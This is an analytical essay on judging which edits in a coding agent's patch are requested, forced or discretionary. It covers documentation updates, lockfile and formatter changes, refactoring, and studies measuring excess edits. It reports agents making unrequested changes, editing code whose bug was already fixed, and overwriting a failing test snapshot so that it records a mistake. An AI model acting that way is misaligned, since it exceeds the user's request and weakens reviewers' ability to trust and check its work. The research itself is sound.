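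Some of GPT-5.5's 25 unneeded edits may have been reasonable. For some of the items labelled as needing no update, the only evidence was that nobody had changed the documentation within 90 days, and people sometimes forget to. Merged human patches are also an imperfect standard. One for the Pants build tool gave readers a deployment command that fails because of a stray slash. The benchmark also ran each agent only once per item and without internet access, which was blocked because 31% of runs in an earlier version had found the original pull request online.

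The paper discloses that its lead author, Frances Liu, and one co-author work for Promptless, which sells agents for writing documentation. Promptless stands to gain if people believe that general-purpose agents are bad at documentation, though the researchers released their scoring code and 175 of the items for others to check.

### Pages that agents miss

Liu and colleagues also audited 1,267 patches and traced the problems back to what the agent had done. In 30.1% of the runs, the agent found one plausible page to edit and stopped looking for others that the change affected. Stopping early didn't always leave a visible fault. They labelled 13.3% of the patches as updating one page while leaving a related one out of date.

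A change to Jujutsu, a version-control tool, introduced a new type of value for text that may not be valid in the usual encoding. Three functions documented on the reference page now returned it. GPT-5.6 Sol added a description of the type and corrected the entries for two of the functions, but left the third with its old return type. It also didn't mention that converting the new type to ordinary text can fail. The patch scored 44.4. Missing the third entry is much like updating the calls in `cart.py` and `invoice.py` but forgetting the one in `email.py`, except that an outdated entry won't make a program stop with an error.

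Only 0.2% of patches added material about unrelated topics. That category excludes companion edits, which are changes to other pages needed for consistency, so an agent that corrects four pages for one change isn't penalized. A scope metric for code could include the same exemption.

### Whether the shop's reference page has to change

According to Liu and colleagues, agents that edit documentation needlessly tend to find a page that mentions a familiar name from the code change and start writing, without first establishing that the change creates behaviour a user can "invoke, observe, or act on". An internal rename, a speed improvement or a new test usually creates no such behaviour.

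For unit 8, the users are the shop's own programmers, who read the reference page for `format_price` and call the function. Anybody who copies the old one-argument call from the page will get an error, so the page has to change.

Suppose the shop also has a help page that says prices are in US dollars. Customers never call `format_price`, and the prices they see stay in dollars until somebody changes the shop's currency setting, so the page should stay as it is for now. If an agent changed it to say euros, the page would be wrong until the setting changed.

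The test does not determine whether the code change itself was wanted. Customers could notice the changed discounts in unit 14, so if the shop has a page explaining how it calculates discounts, the fix may make it necessary to update that page. But the agent decided to make the fix without being asked, so the update is also unrequested. The renamed variable in unit 12 is unrequested too, but it needs no documentation update because nobody outside the function can tell that it happened.

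If a script builds the reference page from the code, the agent should run the script instead of editing the page by hand, as with other generated files.

### When a written rule makes an edit required

Whether unit 7 is required depends on the shop's rules. Without a rule, a test in euros is a sensible extra that many reviewers would welcome. If the shop's contribution guide, which tells programmers how to submit changes, requires a test for every new behaviour, unit 7 becomes part of the request and leaving it out would be under-editing. This is because someone who asks for a change normally wants one that the project will accept.

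A rule can also make a patch incomplete by requiring an edit that isn't among its units. Suppose the guide requires a line in the changelog, the file that lists what is new in each version, whenever a function's signature changes. None of the fourteen units adds that line, so the patch is incomplete under this guide, though it was complete under the other with the same code and request. A scope metric therefore needs to use the project's rules as well as the request and the patch.

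A project's rules can appear outside a formal guide. In METR's 2025 study, a reply to an issue from Hypothesis specified which new file the tests should go in and which setting to add. The agent received the reply along with the issue, so that file was part of the request too. METR marked the agent's tests as inadequate. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* recommends putting testing guidance, including when to use mocks, in the configuration files that agents read before they start work. A project that does this applies the same rule to the agent and the metric.

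When a project has no written rule, its history is the next best evidence of what a change requires. If nearly every past change to `pricing.py` came with a test, a reviewer will expect one. Agents seem to follow their own habit rather than the project's. Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported pull requests add tests more often than human ones in most projects, and that the difference in odds is greatest in projects whose developers rarely add any. The extra tests in those projects may be good for the code, but past practice doesn't show that they were required.

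A rule about tests requires only the edits it describes. A rule that requires a test in euros doesn't justify adding twelve more for currencies the shop will never use. The user can also override a rule, for example by saying that a colleague is already writing the tests. The agent should then leave them out, even though the guide requires them.

The guard in unit 13 is a harder case. Returning an empty string for a missing price is a new behaviour, so the guide's rule applies to it as much as to the euro prices. An agent that adds the guard therefore has to test it, and could cite the rule if a reviewer objected to the extra test. But the rule covers only what must accompany a new behaviour, so it would have required nothing if the agent had left the guard out.

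## Lockfiles, generated files and automatic formatting

Other programs, not the agent, wrote the type stubs in unit 9, the lockfile half of unit 10 and the reformatted lines in unit 11. Like the references that change after a rename, these edits can make up most of a patch without involving a decision. But the agent chooses which command to run, and of two commands that both leave the shop working, one may also upgrade dozens of libraries.

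### How package managers rewrite a lockfile

A manifest usually gives a range of acceptable versions for each library. In npm's notation, `^7.0.0` means 7.0.0 or any later version below 8.0.0. When somebody runs `npm install` without naming a package, npm installs the exact versions in the lockfile if they fall inside the manifest's ranges. If somebody has changed a range from `^7.0.0` to `^8.0.0`, the locked version no longer fits, so npm selects a new one and updates the lockfile.

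A minimal lockfile update keeps every version that still fits the manifest's ranges, while a full refresh upgrades every package as far as those ranges allow. According to npm, `npm update` does a full refresh unless the user names particular packages, and by default it doesn't change the ranges in the manifest.

When a user runs `cargo update` with a package name, Cargo, Rust's package manager, updates that package and changes its dependencies only if the update requires it. Without a package name, the command updates everything. `cargo generate-lockfile` sounds like a routine repair, but if a lockfile already exists, it rebuilds the file with the latest available version of every package. An agent that deletes a lockfile to get past an error and then reinstalls also updates everything, because no recorded versions remain.

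Python's package managers have moved towards changing as little of the lockfile as possible. `poetry lock` used to refresh everything, but Poetry 2.0.0 made the minimal update the default "to prevent accidental updates of the lock file" and moved the old behaviour to a separate option. An agent that runs `poetry lock` on two machines can therefore get very different patches if their Poetry versions differ. Diamond Light Source, a British research facility, publishes a Python project template that uses uv, a newer manager. The template's commit hook and continuous integration both run `uv sync`, which adds new libraries to the lockfile but upgrades an existing one only if the manifest requires it.

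| Package manager | Minimal update | Full refresh |
|---|---|---|
| npm | `npm install` | `npm update` |
| Cargo | `cargo update` with a package name | `cargo update` without one, or `cargo generate-lockfile` |
| Poetry 2.0.0 and later | `poetry lock` | `poetry lock --regenerate` |
| uv | `uv sync` | `uv sync --upgrade` |

Suppose the web shop's lockfile lists 60 libraries, and the new currency library needs two others that aren't listed. A minimal update adds three entries. A full refresh adds the same three and might also upgrade 25 of the 60, including the one that draws the invoices. The tests may pass either way, and if the invoice layout shifts a month later, developers will have little reason to suspect the commit that added the currency library.

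### Generators and formatters

The web shop's generator is the script that reads the Python code and writes the type stubs. Other projects generate an API client, the code that calls a web service, from a machine-readable description of that service, so changing one field in the description can alter hundreds of lines. Some generated files record how to reproduce them. For example, Astral's uv puts the command at the top of the list of exact versions it writes.

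A test snapshot is also a generated file. The first time the test runs, it saves the code's output, and later runs compare new output with the saved copy. When a change in the output is intended, a programmer runs a command that overwrites the saved copy.

A formatter usually rewrites each file it processes in full, and the result depends on its settings. Oxc's *Configuration*, part of the manual for the JavaScript formatter Oxfmt, explains that most teams commit a settings file so that programmers' machines, editors and continuous integration all produce the same style. It adds that Oxfmt uses its own defaults if it finds no such file.

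### A regeneration test

Because programs made these edits, a reviewer or a scope metric can run the programs again and see whether they produce the same result. The following test is a proposal and not an established method, although existing tools do parts of it:

1. Start from the repository as it was before the agent's work, including the old lockfile and the old generated files.
2. Apply only the source edits already accepted as requested or forced.
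3. Run the project's own tools, in the versions and with the settings that the project specifies.
4. Compare each resulting file with the agent's version.

If the two match exactly, the edit is consequential, because anyone who made the accepted edits and followed the project's routine would have got the same file. Any difference between them came from some other choice.

Unit 9 passes because the script, run after unit 1, writes a stub file whose only change is the new signature of `format_price`. Unit 11 passes because the formatter makes the same changes to `cart.py` once the updated call is in place. If the agent had opened another file only to rename a variable, no accepted edit would touch that file. With only the accepted edits applied, the hook would not format it, so the formatting would be a remainder, and the reviewer could reject it along with the rename.

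The old lockfile in step 1 makes it possible to tell a minimal update from a full refresh, but existing checks mostly don't use it. `npm ci` stops with an error if the lockfile and the manifest disagree, and it never rewrites either file. Cargo's `--locked` option and uv's `uv lock --check` are similar. In *CI*, a commit to a Tor Project repository, Jackson added `--locked` to one automatic build and confirmed that the build failed while the lockfile was out of date. All of these check only that the lockfile is consistent with the manifest, so a fully refreshed lockfile also passes, since each upgraded version still fits its range. Astral notes that uv doesn't treat a lockfile as outdated when new releases appear, which is sensible for a build but means that the check accepts both old and new versions. Regenerating from the old lockfile would show the web shop's 25 upgrades as a remainder.

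Maven-Lockfile, a tool for Java projects, comes closest to the full test. Its continuous integration action, described in *Maven-Lockfile* (2025), generates a new lockfile and commits it to the pull request when the pull request changes the manifest or the lockfile. When neither has changed, the action checks the existing lockfile and fails the build if it is wrong. Regenerating the file replaces whatever the agent left there, so nobody has to judge the agent's version.

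Sometimes a generated file is out of date before the agent starts. For example, a colleague might have changed the signature of a delivery function last week and forgotten to run the stub script. When the agent runs the script for `format_price`, it also updates the delivery function's entry. Both updates pass the test, which is fair to the agent because the script can't make one without the other. A reviewer can identify the overdue lines by running the script on the untouched repository. By that check, all of unit 11 was overdue.

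### Tool versions, dates and edited lockfiles

Rerunning the package manager doesn't always reproduce the agent's lockfile exactly. A reviewer who does this a month later may get a newer release of the currency library. npm has a `before` option that ignores anything published after a given date, and Cargo has an experimental equivalent that its manual describes as a best-effort filter. Cargo can also choose different versions offline, because it then considers only the packages already on the machine, and agents often work in isolated environments. Even the same inputs can produce different files. For example, Poetry 2.4.0 fixed a bug that made the order of some details in the lockfile vary between runs. A practical version of the test should ignore ordering and select versions as of the date of the agent's work.

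A newer version of a package manager can rewrite an entire lockfile. Versions 5 and 6 of npm wrote lockfiles in one format, and version 9 and later use another. When a recent npm installs a package in a project with an old lockfile, it automatically adds the information that the old format lacked, so an agent that adds one library can produce a patch that touches every entry. If the project specifies npm 6, regenerating the lockfile with that version adds only the new entries, which shows that the other changes were not needed to add the library.

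The agent probably used whichever npm was on its machine rather than choosing the lockfile format deliberately. The change still matters to the team because the newest format is backward compatible only as far as npm 7. In review, a single line about the version mismatch is more useful than flagging thousands of changed lines. If the project doesn't specify an npm version, the one that continuous integration uses is the best substitute.

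A hand-edited lockfile is easier to judge. Each entry in an npm lockfile can include a checksum, a string computed from the contents of the downloaded package. A language model can't work out the checksum from the package's name, and if an agent invents one, the package manager will probably reject it. One of Cargo's own tests checks that Cargo stops with an error when a lockfile contains a wrong checksum. In the unlikely event that the agent types exactly what the tool would have written, there is no reason to object to the entry.

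Some hand edits are useful. If a new release of an indirect dependency breaks the shop, an agent may hold that library at its old version. The regeneration test correctly puts this edit in the remainder, because the agent chose to make it. The edit may still be necessary, which a reviewer can check by removing it and running the shop. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it labels pull requests that update libraries. It counts a pin or rollback that restores compatibility as repair work, but does not count a regenerated lockfile or a generated rebuild without further evidence.

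### Formatting that the project did not ask for

Some coding agents run formatters themselves. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can format files after the agent edits them, but this is off by default, according to the manual page *Formatters*. An Italian version of the page, *Formattatori*, seems to describe an earlier default, under which OpenCode formatted files automatically after every edit. It ran Prettier, a JavaScript formatter, only if the project's manifest listed it, but it ran `gofmt` on Go files whenever that command was installed, whether or not the project used it.

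Suppose the web shop had no formatter and the agent's software ran one with default settings. An edit that adds one call to `cart.py` could then also restyle 300 lines. The project has no formatter for step 3 to run, so all 300 lines are a remainder. If the shop did have a formatter and the agent's software used the same version and settings, the results would match, whichever program started it.

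The formatter changed the 300 lines after the model's edit, so the changes may not have appeared in the model's context. A score for the agent as a whole should still count them, because the reviewer has to review them. A reward for training the model should leave them out unless the reformatting appeared in its context and the model could undo it.

Conflicting formatting settings can make the same lines change repeatedly. Muzammil, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Source Code Hotspots*, searched 91 GitHub repositories for lines that change far more often than the rest of the project and sorted the causes into 15 patterns. "Formatting Ping-Pong", which points to missing or inconsistent automatic formatting, accounted for 9%. An agent with its own formatting settings would add to these repeated changes. The most common pattern, at 26%, was updating a fixed version number. Automated accounts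 made 74% of the edits to the frequently changed lines, but the researchers selected the projects in October 2024, so few of those accounts can have been current coding agents.

### Re-recorded snapshots

A re-recorded snapshot normally passes the regeneration test, even when it records a mistake. Suppose the shop has a snapshot of the cart page, and unit 1 mistakenly drops the final zero from every price. The snapshot test fails, the agent overwrites the recording, and the new file shows "$19.5". Anyone who ran the same command after unit 1 would get the same file, which shows that the agent didn't type the snapshot by hand, but not that the price is right.

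Tools generate snapshots, lockfiles and type stubs, but snapshots should be treated differently because a snapshot is an assertion about behaviour. It should change only where the request contradicts it, like the expected text in the shop's old test. The reviewer should reject the new recording and look for the fault in unit 1.

The regeneration test is more useful when the snapshot changes because of an unrequested edit. Suppose the cart page also shows a discount, which the rounding fix in unit 14 changes by one cent. Step 2 leaves out unit 14 because the request doesn't require it. The regenerated snapshot therefore shows the old discount, and the remaining one-cent difference leads the reviewer to the rounding fix.

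### The added library

Unit 10 combines two edits that need different verdicts. Once the manifest lists the currency library, the package manager has to add that library and its two dependencies to the lockfile, so those three entries are consequential. The manifest line instead resulted from the agent's decision about how to write unit 1, whether the agent typed the line or ran a command that named the library.

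The regeneration test doesn't show whether the shop should have that library, because step 2 takes the list of accepted source edits as given. The reviewer makes that decision once, on the manifest line, and the lockfile entries stay or go with it. The reviewer might reject the line if a few currency symbols in `pricing.py` would have been enough. If the user had asked for that library by name, the manifest line would have been forced as well.

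The decision to add the library deserves attention even though the manifest line is short, because the shop now depends on code that its own programmers didn't write and will have to keep up to date. A removal test counts the library as needed, so an unrequested choice of this kind can easily get a clean score.

Research on agents' pull requests has concentrated on the manifest. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counts new libraries there and ignores lockfiles because they list many packages that the repository doesn't use directly. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) also uses the manifest. It classifies each change as an addition, removal or version update and checks whether the chosen version had known security flaws at the time. The manifest is the right place to look for deliberate choices, but a full lockfile refresh can leave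 it unchanged, so neither method would detect an agent that upgraded 25 libraries by running the wrong command.

*YUL* (2026) describes a tool that intervenes earlier, when an agent tries to save a manifest with a new library in it. The tool looks up the latest release of each dependency. If one is out of date or doesn't exist, the tool blocks the edit and returns instructions for fixing it. It doesn't check whether the task needed the library. It could also enlarge the patch, because it approves the file only when every dependency is up to date. An agent that adds one library to an old project may apparently have to upgrade the others first. Unless the project has adopted that rule, those upgrades would be a remainder, much like the formatting that an agent's software adds on its own.

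### What the whitespace figure measures

Rahman and colleagues found that 18.8% of content modifications made to code after it was merged touched only whitespace. The code dated from December 2024 to July 2025, and the researchers recorded the first later commit that changed or deleted each line. People made most of the modifications to the agents' lines, so the figure is not the share of agents' edits that are only formatting.

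Whitespace-only edits made up 21.0% of modified lines by Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, 18.9% of those by four other agents, and 18.4% of those from human pull requests. Roughly three fifths of the modified lines came from human pull requests, so the pooled figure mostly reflects human code. These percentages exclude deleted lines. With deletions included, the rate was between 11% and 13% in each group.

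Some whitespace edits come from changes to what the program does. If a programmer wraps ten lines in a new `if` statement, those lines change only in indentation, although the program now behaves differently. This seems to be common. In their second count, Rahman and colleagues ignored modifications, such as renames and reformatting, that left the structure of the surrounding function unchanged. For human code, these were only 5.8% of the modifications that they could classify, about half the whitespace-only share. Many of the whitespace edits must therefore have come with a structural change to the same function, or fallen in code that the researchers couldn't classify. Formatters may also change more than whitespace, for example by replacing quotation marks or splitting a line in three. The 18.8% is thus a poor estimate of how much formatters do.

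When an agent leaves out an edit that a project's tools require, somebody else may have to make it later. In one commit in the data, from a project called lingo.dev, somebody restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, to "fix failing workflow". If Devin had run the project's style check before submitting its work, the original patch would have included those changes. A metric that penalised formatting would have scored a patch with those changes lower than the one Devin submitted.

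Generated files can distort a measurement far more than whitespace. Of the researchers' initial 854,139 lines, 205,180 were generated or copied from other projects, and 96% of those came from human pull requests, mostly in one bundled file. By the end of the study, people or tools had modified 46.5% of the lines from human pull requests with these lines included, but 25.0% after excluding them and a few thousand more generated lines.

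Many researchers remove formatting before they measure anything. Milanese and colleagues stripped comments, blank lines and indentation from Java files, and discarded 870 agent-supported and 1,315 human pull requests because no difference in the Java code remained. That is safe in Java, where indentation has no effect. In Python, indenting a line by four more spaces can move it inside an `if` statement, so the same filter would delete real changes from the web shop's patch.

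### Keeping automatic changes apart

A project can avoid edits like unit 11 by formatting the whole repository once, in a commit that does nothing else. Reviewers don't need to read that commit line by line, because they can rerun the formatter and compare the results. The commit interferes with `git blame`, which shows the last commit to change each line, because most lines would now lead to the formatting commit. Git can read a list of commits to ignore and attribute the lines to earlier ones. GitHub does the same on its blame pages if the repository keeps the list in a file named `.git-blame-ignore-revs`.

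This works only if the formatting has its own commit. If the project ignored the commit that contains unit 11, it would also skip the new call in `cart.py`. Separate commits within one pull request may not be enough, because many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when merging. Of the 2,794 merged pull requests that Rahman and colleagues analysed, only 219 used an ordinary merge that kept the original commits, and most of the rest were apparently squashed. A large reformatting is therefore safest in its own pull request.

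Another option is to format only the lines a change touches. Darker does this for Python, and `git clang-format` does it for C and related languages. With such a tool in the commit hook, unit 11 would not exist. However, old code keeps its old style until somebody edits it, so a file can contain two styles for years.

A project can list generated files in a settings file called `.gitattributes`, and GitHub will then collapse them in pull requests, so that reviewers see only each file's name unless they click on it. GitHub collapses many lockfiles by default. Collapsing saves reviewers from scrolling through thousands of lines, but it also hides a hand edit, 25 unrelated upgrades or an agent's accidental upgrade of the invoice library. A project that collapses these files should therefore have continuous integration regenerate them from the old versions and report any difference.

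## Refactoring, extra checks and neighbouring fixes nobody asked for

In units 12 to 14 of the web shop's patch, the agent, not a tool, chose to rename a variable, return an empty string for a missing price and correct the rounding of discounts. Edits of these kinds can still be necessary, usually because the request made the old code wrong.

### Refactoring that prepares for the change

Suppose the new `format_price` has to turn "EUR" into "€", and a long function for the cart page already contains a few lines that do this. The agent can copy those lines or move them into a small function that both places call. Moving them means editing cart code that the request doesn't mention.

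There is a good case for the move. A copy would leave the shop with two lists of currency symbols, and eventually somebody would update only one of them. Many programmers also like to rearrange code first, without changing what it does, so that the change itself is short and easy to check. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 suggests asking the model to reuse existing logic where it can, and here the agent can't do that without moving the lines.

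Still, the euro prices would work without the move, so the refactoring is discretionary. It would count as needed under a removal test anyway, because the new `format_price` calls the function that the move created. As with the currency library in unit 10, the need comes from the agent's own design. A reviewer can check whether the requested edit uses what the refactoring produced. If it does, the refactoring is at least a reasonable way to do the job, and the agent can put it in its own commit, where the existing tests should pass unchanged. If nothing else in the patch uses it, the refactoring wasn't preparation for the requested edit.

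### Checks on the input

The argument for the guard in unit 13 is that the agent was already rewriting the function, and that a page with a blank price is better than one that crashes.

The agent can check whether any caller could pass `None`. If no caller could, the guard never triggers, and later readers will wonder what it is for. If one could, the shop's code already has a bug that the user didn't mention, and the guard may be the wrong fix, because a blank total on an invoice is arguably worse than an error that someone would notice.

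A check on the currency, however, would be part of the requested edit. Before unit 1, nobody could pass `format_price` an unknown currency. Now a caller might pass "EURO" by mistake, and the agent has to decide what happens then.

Anthropic's general guide to its current models, *Prompting best practices*, suggests telling the model to validate only what comes from users or outside services, and to trust the project's own code. By that rule the guard doesn't belong in `format_price`, since all three callers are the shop's own code. If prices came from a supplier's data feed, a check might well be worth adding, but where the feed enters the shop rather than in `format_price`.

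Extra checks are the most common kind of excess in the single-function study by Zhu and colleagues. They had GPT-5.5 label 530 working repairs that changed far more than the bug required, and each repair could get more than one label. Of the 530, 64.2% added validation, checks or fallbacks, and 63.2% rewrote the calculation instead of patching it. The function's outputs or side effects changed in 34.7%, and 23.6% added features such as extra plotting. GPT-5.5 had written many of these repairs itself, and excluding them lowers the share with added checks to 53.0%.

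### The same bug elsewhere and a different bug next door

In another example, a user reports that prices on the invoice lose their final zero. The agent finds the faulty line and a copy of it in the code for the email. Fixing only the invoice would probably soon lead to the same complaint about the email.

The wording of the request settles most such cases. If the user wrote "prices lose their final zero", the request covers both copies, and leaving out the email would be under-editing. If the user wrote "fix the final zero on the invoice", the agent should fix the invoice and mention the email. Fixing both anyway would do little harm, because a reviewer who understands one edit will understand the other.

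The rounding fix in unit 14 is harder for the reviewer because it addresses a different bug, in a function unrelated to currencies. The fix still has a strong defence, because the agent had found what looked like a mistake involving money in a file it already understood, and a colleague who noticed that and said nothing would be negligent.

But the agent can report a problem without fixing it. A line in its final message, such as "discounts seem to round half a cent the wrong way, and I haven't changed this", is nearly as useful to the user as the fix, and it leaves the decision to somebody who knows what the accounting system expects. Similarly, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* suggests instructing the model to mention any better approach it sees in a sentence, then continue with the task as asked.

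Fixing a neighbouring bug is part of the job when the request can't work without the fix. For example, if the user asks for the whole shop to sell in euros, the job includes replacing a dollar sign hard-coded in the discount function.

### Code that nothing uses any more

Suppose only the old `format_price` called the helper `add_dollar_sign`. After unit 1, that helper is dead code, meaning no part of the program can reach it. Suppose also that `add_pound_sign` has been dead for three years, since the shop stopped selling in Britain.

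The agent should delete `add_dollar_sign`. The shop still runs if the function stays, so deleting it isn't forced the way the email call is. But the request made the helper useless, and a careful reviewer would send the patch back over the leftover function, much as they would over the outdated reference page. It's also the safer of the two deletions, because the agent has just removed the last call itself and knows why that call was there.

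The same argument doesn't apply to `add_pound_sign`. Any colleague could have deleted it in the past three years, and the currency change doesn't affect it. There may also be a reason to keep it that the code doesn't show. A template might still call it, or the shop might be planning to return to Britain.

A program can tell the two apart. Many languages have tools that list unused code, and running one before and after the patch shows which functions the patch made dead. Removal tests do badly here because restoring `add_dollar_sign` breaks nothing, so they would count its deletion as unneeded. An agent trained on that score would learn to leave behind code that its own patches made dead.

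### Renames for readability

Suppose unit 12 renames a variable in the invoice code from `amt` to `amount`. The agent had to work out what `amt` meant before it could edit the call next to it, and the new name spares the next reader that effort. A correct local rename also can't change what the program does.

Renaming a variable still makes work for other people. The reviewer has to check that every use changed and that the new name doesn't clash with another. A colleague who is editing the same lines gets a merge conflict, which a person has to resolve because Git can't combine the two versions. For one variable in one block this work is tiny, and few reviewers would reject a patch over it. But it grows with the number of names, and an agent that renames one variable for clarity can usually find many more to rename.

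The case for renaming the variable would be much stronger if it had been called `dollars`, because that name would mislead the next reader once the shop began to sell in euros. Such a rename follows from the request, as does deleting `add_dollar_sign`. A scope metric that classed all renames as discretionary would misclassify it.

### Leaving the code better than one found it

Many programmers believe that anyone who works on a file should leave it a little cleaner than they found it, which is often called the boy scout rule. The reasoning is sound up to a point. Code gets worse through many small changes, each too minor to object to, and few teams set aside time to repair the damage. Someone who has just figured out how `pricing.py` works can improve it with less effort than anyone else, but that knowledge fades within weeks. On this view, an agent that notices the rounding mistake and leaves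 it has wasted the best opportunity to fix it.

Agents' cheap labour does less to justify unrequested tidying than it seems to, because the reviewer's effort matters most and agents haven't reduced it. When a person tidies a file, the team keeps somebody who understands the new version, but an agent's understanding normally ends with the conversation, so the reviewer is the only person left who can understand it.

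Reviewers also prefer smaller patches when both versions work. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in each pair addressed the same bug and passed the tests. In 94.8% of the pairs where a majority had a preference, they found the repair closer in size to the smallest fix easier to review.

*Minimal but Complete*, a published page of review advice, states that a change should have one purpose and include enough code, tests, documentation and generated files for that purpose to make sense, so that a reviewer can understand, check and revert it as a whole. If the commit includes the rounding fix and the team reverts it because the euro prices go wrong, the discounts would also return to the old rounding, possibly after the accounting system has adjusted to the new one.

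An unrequested improvement also has less support than a requested one, since often no test covers it and nobody wrote down what it was supposed to achieve. Even improvements that are the main purpose of a patch often fall short. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made things slower, and 14 changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered. The maintainers had presumably examined those changes more closely than a reviewer would examine an unrequested fix.

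The leave-it-better argument is a good reason to make the improvement, but not to put it in this patch. The agent can propose the rounding fix as a separate pull request with its own test. Somebody then has to read and merge that pull request, which for a single renamed variable would take more effort than the change is worth. A team that wants its agents to tidy as they go can write that into the project's rules, which makes tidying part of every request.

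### Measuring excess against a known repair

Zhu and colleagues planted the bugs in their 400 functions themselves, so they knew the smallest repair for each one. The functions are reference solutions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python problems with tests. The bugs include `<` in place of `<=` and off-by-one list indexes, and the researchers kept a problem only if the broken version failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines of code, and half of the repairs change a single token.

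Their measure of size is the normalised edit distance *d*, the smallest number of tokens that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. With *C* for the broken code, *G* for the known repair and *M* for the model's repair, the excess, which is also the penalty in their training reward, is

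E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

If a function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one, *d*(*G*, *C*) is 0.01. A model that replaces 20 tokens has *d*(*M*, *C*) = 0.20, so its excess is 0.19, close to the 0.195 average that Zhu and colleagues found when they simply asked models to fix the function. They also measured added cognitive complexity, a score that rises with extra branches and nesting.

They then repeated the experiment, adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. The table gives the share of functions repaired and the average excess of the working repairs, for six of the models with reasoning switched on.

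| Model | Repaired | Excess | Repaired, with the clause | Excess, with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

All of these models have successors now, so their order may have changed. The effect of the clause is better supported. It lowered the excess in all 50 combinations of model and setting, and raised the share of functions repaired in 40 of them. On average the excess fell to 0.131, the added complexity fell by about a quarter, and the repair rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. Much of the extra code seems to come from default behaviour that models drop when asked.

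With Qwen3-14B, a small model, the original clause reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, and a stricter limit of three changed lines reduced it to 0.024 with almost no loss in repairs. But the limit works only because no repair in the benchmark needs more than two lines. In the web shop, an agent limited to three lines would hit the limit before it reached the email. An instruction to keep the original code doesn't block such edits, since updating a call leaves nearly all of the code unchanged.

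A large excess isn't always a fault. One person checked 100 working repairs with a large excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were legitimate alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

Training can make the habit more lasting. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a still smaller model, on 4,141 programs with planted bugs. When they taught it to copy the smallest repairs, it fixed 93.2% of functions with the kinds of bug it had trained on but only 45.8% with kinds it hadn't, and its score on a general coding benchmark fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. When they used reinforcement learning to reward repairs that were small and worked, the model fixed 78.2% of functions with unfamiliar bugs, with an excess of 0.050, and kept its general coding ability. Rewarding working repairs regardless of size gave an excess of 0.189. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also trains models to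 make smaller repairs.

One control experiment shows a limit of these results. A model rewarded only for small edits, with no credit for passing the tests, still fixed 77.5% of the functions. The researchers point out that this happened because the correct answer in their data is always a small edit. A model trained this way is never trained on a bug whose proper fix touches three other files. It did also make smaller repairs to real Java bugs, but a developer had fixed each of those bugs within a single method.

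### Tasks where the right patch is empty

If an issue has already been fixed, the request requires no changes to the code. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with a benchmark called FixedBench, which consists of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the developer's fix applied before the agent starts. The agent received the original bug report and, in the main version, a repository whose latest commit was the fix. It could add tests, comments and documentation without penalty, but any other change to the code counted as a failure.

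The situation is realistic because bug reports often stay open after the bug is gone. The five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, changed code in 35% to 65% of the tasks. Some of those edits may have been harmless or useful, but they addressed problems nobody had reported.

The wording of the request made a large difference. This table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

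| What the prompt added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address this | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce it first, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

An AI judge's labels for Sonnet's runs suggest why the last prompt worked. With either of the prompts that asked it to reproduce the bug, Sonnet realised in about 80% of tasks that the bug was already fixed. When the prompt didn't say that changing nothing was acceptable, Sonnet often edited the code anyway. Of the runs that ended in an unneeded edit, 87.1% included a fix to a similar problem that the bug report hadn't described, and 47.1% included an edit that did nothing. These shares are approximate because the judge disagreed with people fairly often, especially about which edits did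 nothing. Asking GPT-5.4 mini to reason for longer had no significant effect.

The successful prompt also made the models more likely to leave bugs unfixed. Gloaguen and colleagues also prepared 150 tasks in which a weak model had tried and failed to fix the bug. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks with the bare report and 81.3% with the successful prompt. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rates were 77.3% and 93.6%. Even with the bare report, both models left the code alone more often when it was still broken than when it was fixed. These bugs were harder than average, which may explain part of the difference. But a measure that rewarded agents only for leaving code alone would have scored them higher on the tasks where they did worse.

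### Refactoring on request, ten times over

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tests how long repeated refactoring keeps helping. The experiment used 60 small Java programs, 50 of them textbook algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated user asked an agent to refactor each program ten times in a row, without ever saying what was wrong with it. Across five models, this came to 3,000 turns.

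Only 454 of those turns left the code unchanged. On the algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit after about three turns on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after about five, while the three GPT models mostly kept editing until the end or close to it. Before its first refusal, the most restrained model had changed lines totalling eight times the length of the original program, and GPT-5.4 had changed 31 times its length. No model reliably kept declining after its first refusal, and Opus changed another 6.7 times the program's length when the user kept asking.

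In one respect, the study by Jiang and colleagues isn't evidence about unrequested edits, because the user asked for all of them. They describe this user as semi-adversarial, and a human contractor told ten times to keep refactoring might also keep finding things to change. The study does bear on the leave-it-better argument, because the researchers measured the code after every turn. Complexity and other standard signs of poor quality fell sharply in the first turn and hardly at all afterwards, while coupling, the degree to which classes depend on one another, kept rising. By these measures, one pass of tidying helped even on programs chosen because they were already clean.

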